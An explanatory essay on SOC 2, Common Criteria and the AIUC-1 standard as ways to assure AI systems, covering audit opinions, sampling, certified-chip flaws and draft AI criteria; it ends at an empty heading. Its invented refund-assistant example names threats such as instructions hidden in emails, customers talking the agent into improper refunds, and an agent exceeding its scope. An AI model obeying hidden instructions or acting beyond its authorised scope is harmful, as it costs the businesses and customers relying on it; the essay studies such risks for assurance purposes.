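# SOC 2 and Common Criteria as models for AI assurance

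## How a SOC 2 report is produced and what it attests

SOC 2 and Common Criteria are established ways for an outside party to vouch for the security of technology. In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) examination, an accountant looks at how a company that handles other companies' data, such as a cloud host, protects that data. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme, a laboratory examines one version of one product. People who want independent checks on AI systems and their developers now borrow from both schemes, though neither was originally designed for AI.

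Vendors often blur the words attestation, certification and accreditation in their marketing. An attestation is an independent practitioner's signed opinion on claims made by an organisation's management. A certification is a certifying body's formal finding that a product, system or organisation meets a stated standard. Accreditation is approval of an auditor, laboratory or certifying body as competent to do this work. Common Criteria ends in a certificate, while SOC 2 ends in an attestation. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes the SOC 2 rules, stressed this point about SOC 2 in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. US state law allows only licensed certified public accountants (CPAs) to perform SOC 2 attestations, so the licence largely takes the place of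 accreditation.

AI companies mostly sell to businesses that already have a routine for vetting suppliers, and a SOC 2 report is a large part of that routine. The buyer's security team knows the format, and the developer can give every customer the same report instead of answering each one's questionnaire. Common Criteria appeals because its evaluators examine the product itself and grade the depth of their examination. The accountants are moving towards AI too. Bramwell (2026) reported a joint offering from the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*.

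### What management decides

The management of the company being examined first writes a description of "the system", which determines what the examination covers. CDCK's *SOC 2 Report for the Discourse Software as a Service (SaaS) System* (2026), for example, covers its hosting of Discourse, an open-source forum program. CDCK runs the service partly on its own servers in other firms' data centres and partly on Amazon's cloud. The examination excludes those suppliers. CDCK names the types of control it assumes they have, without disclosing the actual ones, and the auditor's opinion holds only if the suppliers' controls worked. Such exclusions are routine, but if a company's product sends each customer's question to another developer's model, the examination could exclude the model.

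Management also chooses which of five categories the report will cover. Security covers protection against unauthorised access, disclosure and damage. Availability covers whether customers can reach the system, and processing integrity covers whether it processes data completely, accurately, on time and with authorisation. Confidentiality covers information that the company has promised to restrict, and privacy covers only personal information. Every SOC 2 report must include security, as Crowe's *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report* explains. The other four categories are optional, and CDCK chose none of them.

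The security criteria apply to all five categories, so accountants call them the "common criteria" and number them CC1 to CC9. They are unrelated to the Common Criteria scheme for certifying products. Because the names match, a vendor that claims to meet "the common criteria" may mean only that it has a SOC 2 report.

Many criteria in the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives come from the company's own commitments to its customers in contracts, service agreements and public statements. The availability category, for instance, sets no minimum level of performance. CDCK's commitments include taking "industry-standard security precautions" and protecting data at rest and in transit. A company that promises its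 customers little can therefore receive as clean a report as a competitor with stricter commitments.

Management then lists the measures it uses to reduce each risk, called controls, and matches them to the criteria. One of CDCK's controls for CC8.1, the criterion on managing changes, is that staff document, test where applicable, and approve each change before it goes live. Finally, management signs an assertion that the description is fair and that the controls were well designed and worked.

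### What the accountant tests

A CPA firm then checks that assertion. CDCK's auditor, Schellman, questioned staff, watched them work, and inspected records and settings, relying mostly on inspection. To test the change-approval control, Schellman read the tickets for a sample of changes and inspected the version-control settings that block unapproved code. The report's entry for this test doesn't give the number of changes in the year or the sample size. Schellman says it sets sample sizes by professional judgement, based partly on how many failures it expects and how many it could tolerate.

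In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the system description and on the design of the controls at one date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated over a period, and lists the tests and their results. CDCK's report is a Type 2 covering 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2026. Type 1 reports are quicker to get, and young companies often start with one, but a control can be well designed on the date assessed and lapse a week later. A SOC 3 report gives the opinion without the detailed tests.

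The auditor's opinion can take four forms. An unmodified opinion, which salespeople call "clean", means that the auditor accepts management's claims in all material respects. A qualified opinion accepts them except for a named problem. An adverse opinion rejects them because the failures are both serious and widespread. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence to judge disclaims, or gives no opinion.

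A SOC 2 report can contain an unmodified opinion even when some controls failed. CDCK's staff were supposed to review who had access to its systems, and who had physical access to the data centres, every quarter. Schellman sampled all four quarters of the twelve-month period and found that staff had missed both reviews in two of them. It still gave an unmodified opinion. Schellman states that a failed test is not necessarily a weakness in the system as a whole, because other controls may make up for it. That may well be right in this case, since a missed review does not mean that anyone had access they shouldn't have. But a customer who reads only the opinion won't learn about the missed reviews. CDCK's management replied that it had set up automated reminders, and Schellman expressed no opinion on that reply.

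Pawlicki says that a SOC 2 examination gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. The level of assurance is how confident the auditor must be before signing. It does not describe the scope of the examination, which management sets.

### An invented example: one missing approval

Suppose that a company sells an AI assistant for customer service. (The company and its numbers are invented.) Over twelve months it made 120 changes to the deployed model, including new fine-tuning runs and new system instructions. One of its controls is that a senior engineer approves each change before release. The auditor picks 25 of the 120 and reads the tickets. Twenty-four show an approval and one does not. In the Type 2 report, the entry would look roughly like this:

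| Control | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A senior engineer approves each change to the deployed model before release. | Inspected the tickets for a sample of 25 changes. | One of 25 changes sampled had no documented approval. |

One in 25 is 4%, which scales up to about five unapproved changes in the year. The uncertainty around that figure is large. If D of the 120 changes lacked approval, and the auditor drew the 25 at random, the chance of finding at most one of them is

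[C(120 − D, 25) + D × C(120 − D, 24)] / C(120, 25),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With D = 19 the chance is about 5.5%, and with D = 20 it drops to 4.4%. So at the usual 95% confidence level the auditor can rule out 20 or more unapproved changes, and cannot rule out 19. Even a spotless sample of 25 would be compatible with 12. If the auditor chose the tickets by judgement, as the standards allow, the arithmetic doesn't apply and the reader has only the auditor's word that the sample was representative.

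The missing approval probably would not change the opinion by itself. The auditor would first ask what happened. Perhaps the engineer approved an urgent fix by phone and forgot to record it. The auditor might then test more tickets, or look for another control that covers the same risk, such as a software setting that blocks any release without approval. If the extra tickets were in order, or the setting was on all year, the opinion would most likely stay unmodified and the exception would appear in the table. If four of the next 25 tickets also lacked approval, and no other control prevented unapproved releases, the auditor could conclude that the company had not met CC8.1 and qualify the opinion. No fixed percentage of missing approvals determines this. If the company could not produce a reliable list of its changes, the auditor might disclaim an opinion.

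None of this evidence concerns the assistant's behaviour, because the auditor read tickets and did not query the model. The test is whether an engineer approved each change, so an approved fine-tuning run that made the assistant invent refund policies would pass, while an unapproved but harmless typo correction would fail. Adding processing integrity to the scope would bring the report closer to what a buyer of AI wants to know, since that category covers accurate processing. But the auditor would still judge the company's controls against the company's own promises, so a developer that promised no particular accuracy would leave the auditor without a standard for measuring it.

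### The checkbox critique and the Delve allegations

Critics call much of SOC 2 checkbox assurance, meaning that it records that the required items are present without testing whether they reduce risk. Vendors' incentives encourage this. The vendor sets the scope, chooses the auditor and pays for the audit, and many vendors want a report only because a customer's contract requires one. Such vendors have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest auditor who will sign the report.

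Software has made the problem worse. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reports that dozens of companies now sell tools that collect evidence for a SOC 2 examination, and that some promise results in weeks or even hours. Most of these companies are not CPA firms and cannot sign an opinion, so some steer clients to networks of accounting firms, often small ones, that sign large numbers of opinions. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said of the resulting reports, "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same." Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, said mid-sized firms face "intense fee pressures".

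These critics have a stake in the dispute, since O'Brien and Linton work for established firms that lose business to cheaper ones, and the Journal of Accountancy is the profession's own magazine. The tool vendors answer that they make SOC 2 more efficient and open it to companies that could not otherwise afford it, and the critics partly agree. Pulling evidence directly from a client's systems is surely better than asking for screenshots. Their complaint is that the auditor's judgement can suffer when someone else has already promised the client a date, a price and a clean result.

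In March 2026, accusers alleged that 493 of 494 leaked reports tied to Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, were nearly identical. Delve denied the allegations. That April, Pawlicki discussed quick-turn reports and described vendors "allegedly" promising clean opinions and drafting boilerplate for CPAs who had done no work. She did not name any company.

The figure of 493 doesn't prove much until it is broken down, because honest SOC 2 reports share a great deal of text. In CDCK's report, management's assertion and Schellman's opinion match almost word for word because the profession standardises both. Two small software companies on the same cloud may well have similar controls too. But the system description, risks, sample sizes and exceptions depend on the client, so they should not repeat from one report to the next. If they are identical across hundreds of companies, it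 is hard to see how anyone examined each one.

### The profession's reply

The AICPA has adopted much the same test. CPA firms that do this work undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a selection of their engagements. In May 2026 the AICPA alerted its reviewers to the problem of copied reports, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm's engagements have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests because nobody tailored them to the client, the reviewer should treat the engagements as "nonconforming", meaning that they depart materially from professional standards. The AICPA also warned that a reviewer who reads only one file will often miss this. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners.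 AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews directly from 1 June 2026.

This check is sensible and takes little effort, since comparing two reports is enough to reveal a template. But a firm that fails peer review faces mostly corrective measures, such as revising its quality system or having an outsider review finished work. Peer review also doesn't cover signatories who never enrolled in it or who aren't CPAs. Pawlicki responds that such people are breaking state law, which leaves enforcement to the states.

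The AICPA is also exploring a SOC Quality Center. Membership could signal an audit firm's quality and help buyers tell auditors apart, although it could also become another formality.

In the meantime, readers have to do much of the checking themselves. The Journal of Accountancy advises companies to look into a CPA firm's size, capacity and peer review results before hiring it, and to ask how it will sample and how it stays independent. Once the report is finished, Linton would ask whether it fits the particular system, whether the controls match the industry's risks, and whether the tests suit the controls. Heavy reliance on inquiry is a bad sign because it means the auditor took the client's word. For an AI product, the first question is whether the model falls inside the system boundary at all.

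### The 2026 draft criteria

The AICPA first proposed addressing AI in the SOC 2 criteria on 28 October 2026, when it published a draft revision. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reported that the draft has new passages on AI governance, model monitoring, training data management, disclosure that an output came from AI, and the risks of automated decisions. The new passages also cover prompt manipulation (wording an input so that the model misbehaves) and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). Secureframe, which sells compliance software, counts 50 criteria in the draft, down from 61. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the revision, the new criteria will apply to engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027, with earlier use allowed. Until then auditors work from the 2017 criteria, whose guidance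 the AICPA last revised in 2022.

A second draft, released in November, would update the criteria for management's description of its system, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (isaacobannon, 2026). The description is where a company discloses, or leaves out, that its service depends on a model.

The October draft presents its AI material as "points of focus", which are notes under each criterion listing characteristics important to meeting it. The draft's effect therefore depends on the status of these notes, which are not binding under the current rules. The AICPA lets management adapt them or substitute others, and an auditor need not assess whether the company has addressed each one. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* likewise says that the company and its auditor should decide whether the controls materially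 meet the criterion itself.

In practice, points of focus are treated more like requirements. When the AICPA revised them in 2022, the audit firm Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* told clients that they introduced "new control requirements". EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) was more careful, but still warned that companies might have to change their controls to comply. An auditor with a checklist will probably ask about every item on it, and a company that wants a smooth examination will prepare answers. The AI points of focus are therefore likely to bring AI controls into many SOC 2 reports without obliging any auditor to test for them. Unless the final text makes them binding, an AI company could receive an unmodified opinion in 2028 even if nobody had tested any control against prompt manipulation. Customers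 would have to check the report's list of tests to see whether such a control was included.

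## How Common Criteria evaluates a product

A Common Criteria laboratory has to try to break into the product it evaluates, while a SOC 2 auditor does not. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) dates the scheme to 1994, when six governments in North America and Europe merged three older sets of security criteria. One aim was to spare vendors from repeating the same evaluation in each country. The scheme is now an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408.

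### From the Security Target to the certificate

The developer first defines the Target of Evaluation, the exact product version and configuration that the laboratory will examine. The target can omit parts of the product that the customer buys. If a vendor leaves out a firewall's remote-management feature, for example, the certificate provides no assurance about that feature. As in SOC 2, the party under examination largely decides what the examination covers.

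The developer then writes a Security Target, which lists the threats that the product should withstand and the assumptions the developer makes about the product's surroundings, for example that it sits in a locked room and that trained staff operate it. The developer derives objectives from these threats and assumptions, then derives detailed requirements from the objectives. If the threat is that someone intercepts files on their way to a server, the objective is to keep the files confidential in transit, and the requirement is an encrypted channel, which the laboratory can test. The assumptions matter as much as the threats, because evaluators don't test the product against dangers that the assumptions rule out.

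Many developers start from a Protection Profile, a reusable statement of threats, assumptions and requirements for one type of product, such as smart cards or databases. A profile makes competing products easier to compare and stops a vendor from choosing only easy threats. Profiles are not always required. Combitech's *Current certifications* lists 2026 evaluations of Kyocera printers and a Saab information gateway that used no profile.

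A licensed laboratory checks the Security Target, studies the design documents, reruns some of the developer's tests and attempts its own attacks. A certification body, traditionally a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The product stays on the scheme's public list for five years, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, and then moves to an archive unless the vendor has extended the certificate.

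### What rises from EAL1 to EAL7

Functional requirements state what the product must do, such as locking an account after repeated failed logins. Assurance requirements state how thoroughly the evaluators check that it does so. An Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) is a package of assurance requirements only, so a product with two security functions can hold a higher EAL than one with twenty.

The Common Criteria (2022) text defines the seven levels as follows.

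| Level | What the evaluators gain at this level | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | User guidance, a basic interface specification and their own tests; no help needed from the developer | None specified; evaluators search for publicly known flaws |
| EAL2 | A basic design and the developer's test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller test coverage and checks on the development environment | Basic |
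| EAL4 | A modular design and part of the implementation, such as source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | A semi-formal design, written in a restricted notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A mathematical model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formal design proofs and a complete rerun of the developer's tests | High |

The attacker grades combine factors such as the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge an attack requires. EAL4 is the highest level a developer can usually afford to reach with an existing product. EAL7 suits only small products with a narrow security function, though the sec-certs database lists an EAL7 certificate that France issued for a Thales product in February 2026.

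Sun and colleagues stress that the EAL number does not measure a product's security. If two products have the same necessary features, buyers have better evidence about the one with the higher EAL, because evaluators looked harder and found nothing exploitable. The other product may be just as secure, so Sun and colleagues go a little too far when they add that the one with the higher EAL is more secure.

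Vendors also advertise a plus sign, as in "EAL4+", which means that the evaluation included something beyond the standard package. A buyer can't tell from the label what was added. In Common Criteria's *Protection Profiles*, a 2010 profile for operating systems and a 2026 profile for security chips are both EAL4+. For the operating systems, the plus is a procedure for fixing flaws, while for the chips it includes resistance to attackers of the highest grade.

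### Where a certificate counts

Thirty-six countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 18 that issue certificates and 18 that only recognise them. Members accept one another's evaluations up to EAL2, as well as evaluations against collaborative Protection Profiles, which are written by international groups of vendors, laboratories and governments. If Germany certifies a chip at EAL5, other members need only recognise the work up to EAL2. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its cyber security centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant and that few British developers or buyers wanted it.

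The US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), has largely given up EAL grades as a selling point. It evaluates products against profiles it has approved, and vendors may not drop requirements or add their own. The National Security Agency uses these evaluations for its list of commercial products that can protect classified information. In February 2025 NIAP added a rule that a profile must cover a product's "core functionality". atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12* quotes the definition of this term as the main purpose for which the vendor markets the product. Under this rule, a vendor presumably could not get a US certificate for an AI agent if a laboratory had tested only its login page.

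In the European Union, a single scheme called EUCC has replaced the national ones. ENISA's *EUCC in Application!* (2025) announced that national authorities could issue EUCC certificates from 27 February 2025. The old national schemes have issued no new certificates since March 2026, according to atsec, a testing company. EUCC is voluntary and has two levels, "substantial" and "high". The level depends on the strength of the attacker in the evaluators' tests and not directly on the EAL. Attacker strength is arguably closer to what buyers care about. European Accreditation, the association of bodies that accredit laboratories, arranged a workshop for April 2026 because its members had not yet agreed on how to accredit EUCC laboratories. Certification would become more like SOC 2 if the European Commission extended it from products to an organisation's whole "cyber posture", as Chambers' *Cybersecurity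 2026* (2026) reports it wants to do.

### Windows 2000 at EAL4

In October 2002 Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate, with an added requirement for fixing flaws, for Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3. The Security Target followed the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which appears in Common Criteria's *Archived Protection Profiles* as an EAL3 profile from 1999, so the evaluation was one level higher than the profile required.

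The National Security Agency wrote that profile for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection from accidental or casual breaches. The agency assumed that authorised users would cooperate and that every other computer on the network was under the same management and followed the same security policy. It stated that the profile was unsuitable for protection against determined, well-funded attackers.

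In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2003), Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist then at Johns Hopkins University, interpreted the profile to mean that buyers should not connect the computer to the internet, use it for email, or install software from anyone they did not wholly trust. Almost every buyer of Windows 2000 did all three. Shapiro also argued that EAL4 showed only that Microsoft had done a lot of paperwork about its development process. This second criticism is too harsh, and much weaker than the first, because an EAL4 evaluation also includes independent testing, attempted attacks and a look at some of the code.

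The profile assumed that every connected computer was under the same management, so it did not consider a stranger on the internet sending a malformed message to a Windows 2000 machine. In August 2003 the Blaster worm attacked this way, spreading from machine to machine through a flaw in a network service of Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Victims did not have to click on anything. The certificate was true, but it did not apply to the way people used the product.

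The current US profile for general-purpose operating systems, from 2022, requires only EAL1, but its threats include an attacker on the network. A certificate against this profile is therefore more relevant to a computer on the internet than the EAL4 certificate from 2002.

### Serious flaws in certified chips

Common Criteria probably works best for smart-card chips. The products are small, the laboratories are specialised, and the profiles assume a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip. Two flaws in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon are therefore more troubling than the Windows case.

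Matúš Nemec and colleagues described the first, known as ROCA, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017). RSA encryption is safe only if nobody can work out the two secret prime numbers behind a public key. Infineon's software library picked primes with a special structure, which made the search far shorter. In the worst case, a single processor core needed less than three months to break a 1,024-bit key and about 100 years to break a 2,048-bit key, but an attacker can split the work across thousands of cores. The library had been in devices certified at EAL5+ since at least 2012. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

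The second flaw is EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab published in 2024. The duration of one step in Infineon's signature calculation varied slightly with a secret number. Roche measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions during that step and recovered the secret key of a YubiKey, a small device for secure logins. The attack requires physical possession of the device and about €11,000 of equipment, so most YubiKey owners face little risk. But evaluators were supposed to look for this kind of leak, and by Roche's count they missed it for 14 years, in about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of attack testing.

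Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. In *sec-certs* (2024), Adam Janovsky and colleagues at Masaryk University looked for broader evidence by automatically linking Common Criteria certificates to the US database of known vulnerabilities. They found that some of the stricter assurance requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities on average. This is encouraging, but stricter requirements are most common for simple products such as chips, which may have fewer published flaws anyway. According to the sec-certs site, the links are also automated guesses that no human has reviewed.

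*Chain of Trust* (2024), a related study from the same project, traced references among 5,394 certificates and found that about a dozen certified components each supported at least 10% of all certified products. This concentration helps explain why a single bad library did so much damage in the ROCA case. Evaluators of a passport or bank card usually rely on the existing certificate for the chip inside instead of testing the chip again.

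### Cost, old versions and who pays

Even the scheme's supporters complain that it is expensive and slow. A workshop advertised in the 2026 programme of the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) described certification as "where good products go to slow down". By the time a certificate arrives, the vendor may be selling a newer version. Security patches cause a worse problem, because customers must either stop running the certified version or leave a known vulnerability unpatched.

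The vendor can choose the laboratory and normally pays it. Unlike SOC 2, Common Criteria requires a separate body to approve the laboratory's work before the vendor gets a certificate. A vendor that stops after the laboratory's evaluation never goes through this check. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge tapped two models of payment terminal with simple tools, including a paperclip, and captured card details and PINs. The British payments industry had called such terminals "Common Criteria evaluated". A laboratory had evaluated them, but no certification body had certified them.

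Collaborative Protection Profiles are the scheme's main way of reducing cost and making results consistent. They replace open-ended analysis with a fixed list of requirements and tests, so that two laboratories should reach the same result. However, the evaluation is less deep, and a profile takes years to write and update. In March 2026 CCUF (2026), the forum for the scheme's users, complained that profile writers moving to the 2022 edition also had to consult 263 pages of corrections and interpretations. One month later, ISO published the next edition of the part that defines the EALs, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

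Common Criteria handles outdated versions through certificate maintenance. The developer reports what has changed and why the change does not weaken security. If the certification body agrees that the effect is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without a full evaluation. In NSA's *CSfC Components List*, for example, a program called CertAgent has a certification date of September 2024 and a maintenance update from December 2025. Maintenance works when a developer can show which functions a change affects.

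### Could a laboratory certify an AI agent?

No certified Protection Profile for AI seems to exist yet. In July 2026, no title in the scheme's main list of profiles mentioned AI or machine learning. The CCUF statement from March lists nine technical communities for products such as printers, databases and USB devices, and mentions AI only as a possible new area.

Work is under way to adapt Common Criteria to AI. Ilyes Azouani of CLR Labs, a French laboratory, presented a modular profile for machine-learning systems in ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), but did not claim that anyone had certified it. An ISO project, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, is preparing notes for evaluators of AI functions and may add a class of functional requirements for AI. Another ISO project, described in ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology*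 (2026), aims to rate the effort needed to attack deep-learning systems, including language models and agents. This project is essential for any grade above EAL1, because evaluators can't test against a "moderate" attacker until they agree on what counts as a moderate attack on a model.

To see where the difficulties lie, suppose the invented company lets its customer-service assistant look up orders and issue refunds. The Target of Evaluation could be one exact set of model weights (the numbers learned in training), the system instructions, the gateway through which the assistant uses other software, and the log. The cloud servers and the payment company would be outside the target. The developer may assume that administrators are honest, but the Windows 2000 evaluation shows why it should not assume the same of customers. The threats are that a customer talks the assistant into an improper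 refund, that an attacker hides instructions in an email the assistant reads, that a thief copies the weights, and that the assistant misinforms a customer without any attacker being involved.

| Draft requirement | Possible laboratory test | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway shows an order only to the customer who placed it. | Request other people's orders, through the agent and directly. | Well; this is ordinary access control. |
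| The gateway blocks refunds above €100 unless a member of staff approves. | Send requests just below and just above the limit. | Well |
| Exporting the weights requires two administrators, and the system logs each attempt. | Try to export them from every other type of account. | Well |
| The agent ignores instructions hidden in emails. | Run many known attacks and count the successes. | Partly; the result is a rate for those attacks. |
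| The agent never misleads a customer about refunds. | Ask a large sample of questions. | Badly; nobody can list all the questions or all the misleading answers. |

The first three requirements don't depend on the model's behaviour. Seth Nielson of the security firm Crimson Vista builds on this in ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026). He proposes treating the language model as an untrusted part and surrounding it with predictable "mediator" software. He thinks such a system could be certified at EAL2 under the existing rules. This looks like the most practical route today, and limiting the damage a manipulated agent can do is valuable. But the certificate would mostly cover the mediator software. An agent that wrongly refunded €90 to every customer who asked would still meet the first three requirements.

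Nielson argues for mediators because a product evaluated under Common Criteria is supposed to give the same output for the same input, and a language model may not. Randomness may not be the main obstacle, because fingerprint readers also make mistakes at some rate and the scheme has had profiles for biometric products since at least 2008. The harder problem is that evaluators above EAL1 are supposed to trace each requirement through the design to the part that fulfils it, and at EAL4 they also read some of the implementation. A language model's implementation is billions of numbers, and no evaluator can point to the ones that make it ignore a malicious email.

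Testing can only partly make up for this. If 3,000 independent attacks all fail, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.1%. A million similar attacks a year could still produce up to 1,000 successes. That estimate holds only if real attacks resemble the tested ones, but real attackers will look for methods the laboratory didn't try.

Frequent updates are another problem. The invented company changed its deployed model 120 times in a year, about once every three days. If the Target of Evaluation includes the weights and instructions, each change creates a product that the laboratory has not examined. Maintenance would help little, because a developer can't tell from a fine-tuning run which behaviours it has altered, and so can't easily show that the effect is minor. With Nielson's design, the company could keep changing the model as long as it left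 the gateway alone, and the certificate would stay valid because the evaluators never relied on the model.

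## AIUC-1, Armilla and certification tied to insurance

A certificate for one exact version of an AI agent soon loses its value if the developer changes the agent every three days. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, therefore has outsiders retest the agent at least every three months. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote the standard and also arranges insurance for agents that meet it. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported that AIUC emerged in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. Armilla, a Canadian company, also tests AI products and sells insurance against their failures. Both companies argue that whoever pays for failures has a reason to test honestly.

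### What AIUC-1 requires

The July 2026 text of the standard has 51 requirements in six domains. AIUC included that text with its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to manipulate the agent |
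| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented facts and unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each type of change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |

AIUC-1's requirements break down into 130 controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional, according to *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, which Limebear wrote for ElevenLabs, a certified voice AI company. An agent that writes code faces different requirements from one that answers the phone.

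Some entire requirements are optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting users pause or stop the agent, so an agent can be certified without either. Other requirements are assessed from documents. For catastrophic misuse, the main evidence is test results from the company that developed the underlying model. This may be reasonable, since a customer-service start-up can hardly run its own bioweapons tests, but it means that certification on this point depends on the developer's own claims.

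Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, Limebear says. The vendor looks for gaps and fixes them, AIUC attacks the live system, and an outside auditor reviews the evidence. The certificate lasts twelve months. AIUC repeats the technical tests quarterly, the auditor returns annually, and AIUC may revise the standard each quarter.

Quarterly testing is much better than testing once, but the hypothetical company from the earlier examples would still make about 30 model changes between rounds. AIUC-1 covers those changes through the vendor's own approvals and internal tests. AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board was stricter than testing on a fixed schedule. It said banks should reassess an agent after a change to its model, fine-tuning, instructions or tools.

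### From a requirement to a test

Under requirement D003, the vendor must restrict unsafe tool calls (tool calls are the agent's requests to other software). The agent must not take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions outside its intended scope. AIUC's example is an agent attempting an unauthorised refund, so the requirement fits the invented company's assistant well.

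The auditor would want three kinds of evidence:

- settings that limit the assistant to approved tools and check each request before it runs (D003.1);
- a cap on the number or value of transactions (D003.2);
- records of the tool calls it made (D003.3).

Human approval for sensitive actions (D003.4) is an optional supplement for the vendor. D004 separately requires outside experts to test the tool calls at least every quarter. For the refund assistant, the tester might pose as a customer and ask for someone else's refund, or for €150 when the cap is €100.

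Unlike the mediator design for Common Criteria, this could catch an assistant that refunds €90 to everyone who asks, because a D004 tester could report it for making decisions outside its intended scope. But the text of D004 gives no maximum failure rate, and D003 doesn't specify how large a cap may be, so a reader needs the audit report to learn what counted as a pass.

### Who audits, and which company was first

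Schellman (2026), which audited CDCK's SOC 2 controls, announced on 3 February 2026 that it was the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor. Sensiba, another audit firm, has provisional accreditation, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of operational controls. According to Schellman's announcement and AIUC's own submission, AIUC issues the certificate. Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue it, but the other two sources are better authorities.

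Many certified companies claim to be the first in their category. TechIntelPro's *UiPath Achieves First AIUC-1 Certification for AI Agent Security* (2026) describes UiPath as the first "enterprise automation platform" to be certified, though the title suggests it was first overall. ElevenLabs was the first voice AI company to be certified. Fieldguide (2026) claims to be the first among audit and advisory platforms, and KPMG (2026) the first among the Big Four accounting firms. Intercom claims only to be "one of the first".

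The earliest AIUC-1 record appears to belong to Ada, a customer-support company. The public registry of the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, dates Ada's entry to 22 July 2025. Schellman became the first authorised auditor more than six months later, so no accredited outside auditor can have checked Ada's original certification. A certificate from 2025 may therefore not have gone through today's process.

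The number of tests varies too. ElevenLabs says that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and that its own agents went through 5,835 tests. But UiPath reported over 2,000 evaluations, and KPMG reported just over 900 tests for its aIQ Capture product, so 5,000 is not a minimum.

### "SOC 2 for AI agents"

AIUC itself compares AIUC-1 to SOC 2 in *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M*. The comparison fits the market AIUC hopes to serve, because a vendor can show a buyer's security team both an AIUC-1 certificate and a SOC 2 report, but the two schemes differ a good deal.

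| | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The AICPA, the accountants' professional body | AIUC, a start-up, with advice from outside contributors |
| Who approves auditors? | US states license CPAs | AIUC |
| What do they examine? | A company's controls, judged against its own commitments | An agent's safeguards and its behaviour under attack |
| What is the result? | A CPA's signed opinion, with detailed tests in a Type 2 report | An audit report, a certificate from AIUC and a marketing badge |

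AIUC-1 is stronger than SOC 2 in what it examines, since a SOC 2 auditor can finish without sending the model a question. However, AIUC-1 is less independent. The AICPA also has an interest in SOC 2, because its members sell the audits, but it does not conduct them or sign the opinions.

AIUC-1 is closer in form to Common Criteria than to SOC 2, since in Common Criteria a laboratory attacks a defined product and the process ends in a certificate. But under Common Criteria, a separate certification body reviews the laboratory's work, whereas AIUC writes the requirements, approves the auditors, carries out the attacks and issues the certificate.

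### The AICPA joins in

The AICPA and AIUC launched their joint offering in October 2026. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. Bramwell reported that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

AIUC-1 is useful to buyers because it covers the agent itself, whereas a SOC 2 report can leave the model outside the system boundary. It covers little of the rest of the vendor's business. The partnership also gives AIUC-1 the backing of an established professional body, which published its own draft AI criteria for SOC 2 nine days later.

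The words "comprehensive" and "independent" are too strong, however. Adding a SOC 2 examination doesn't make AIUC independent of its own certificate, and the evidence on weapons still comes from model developers. Buyers should check which findings the CPA's signed opinion covers, because state licensing and peer review apply to the CPA's work but would not automatically extend to tests that AIUC runs.

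### Zeltser's structural questions

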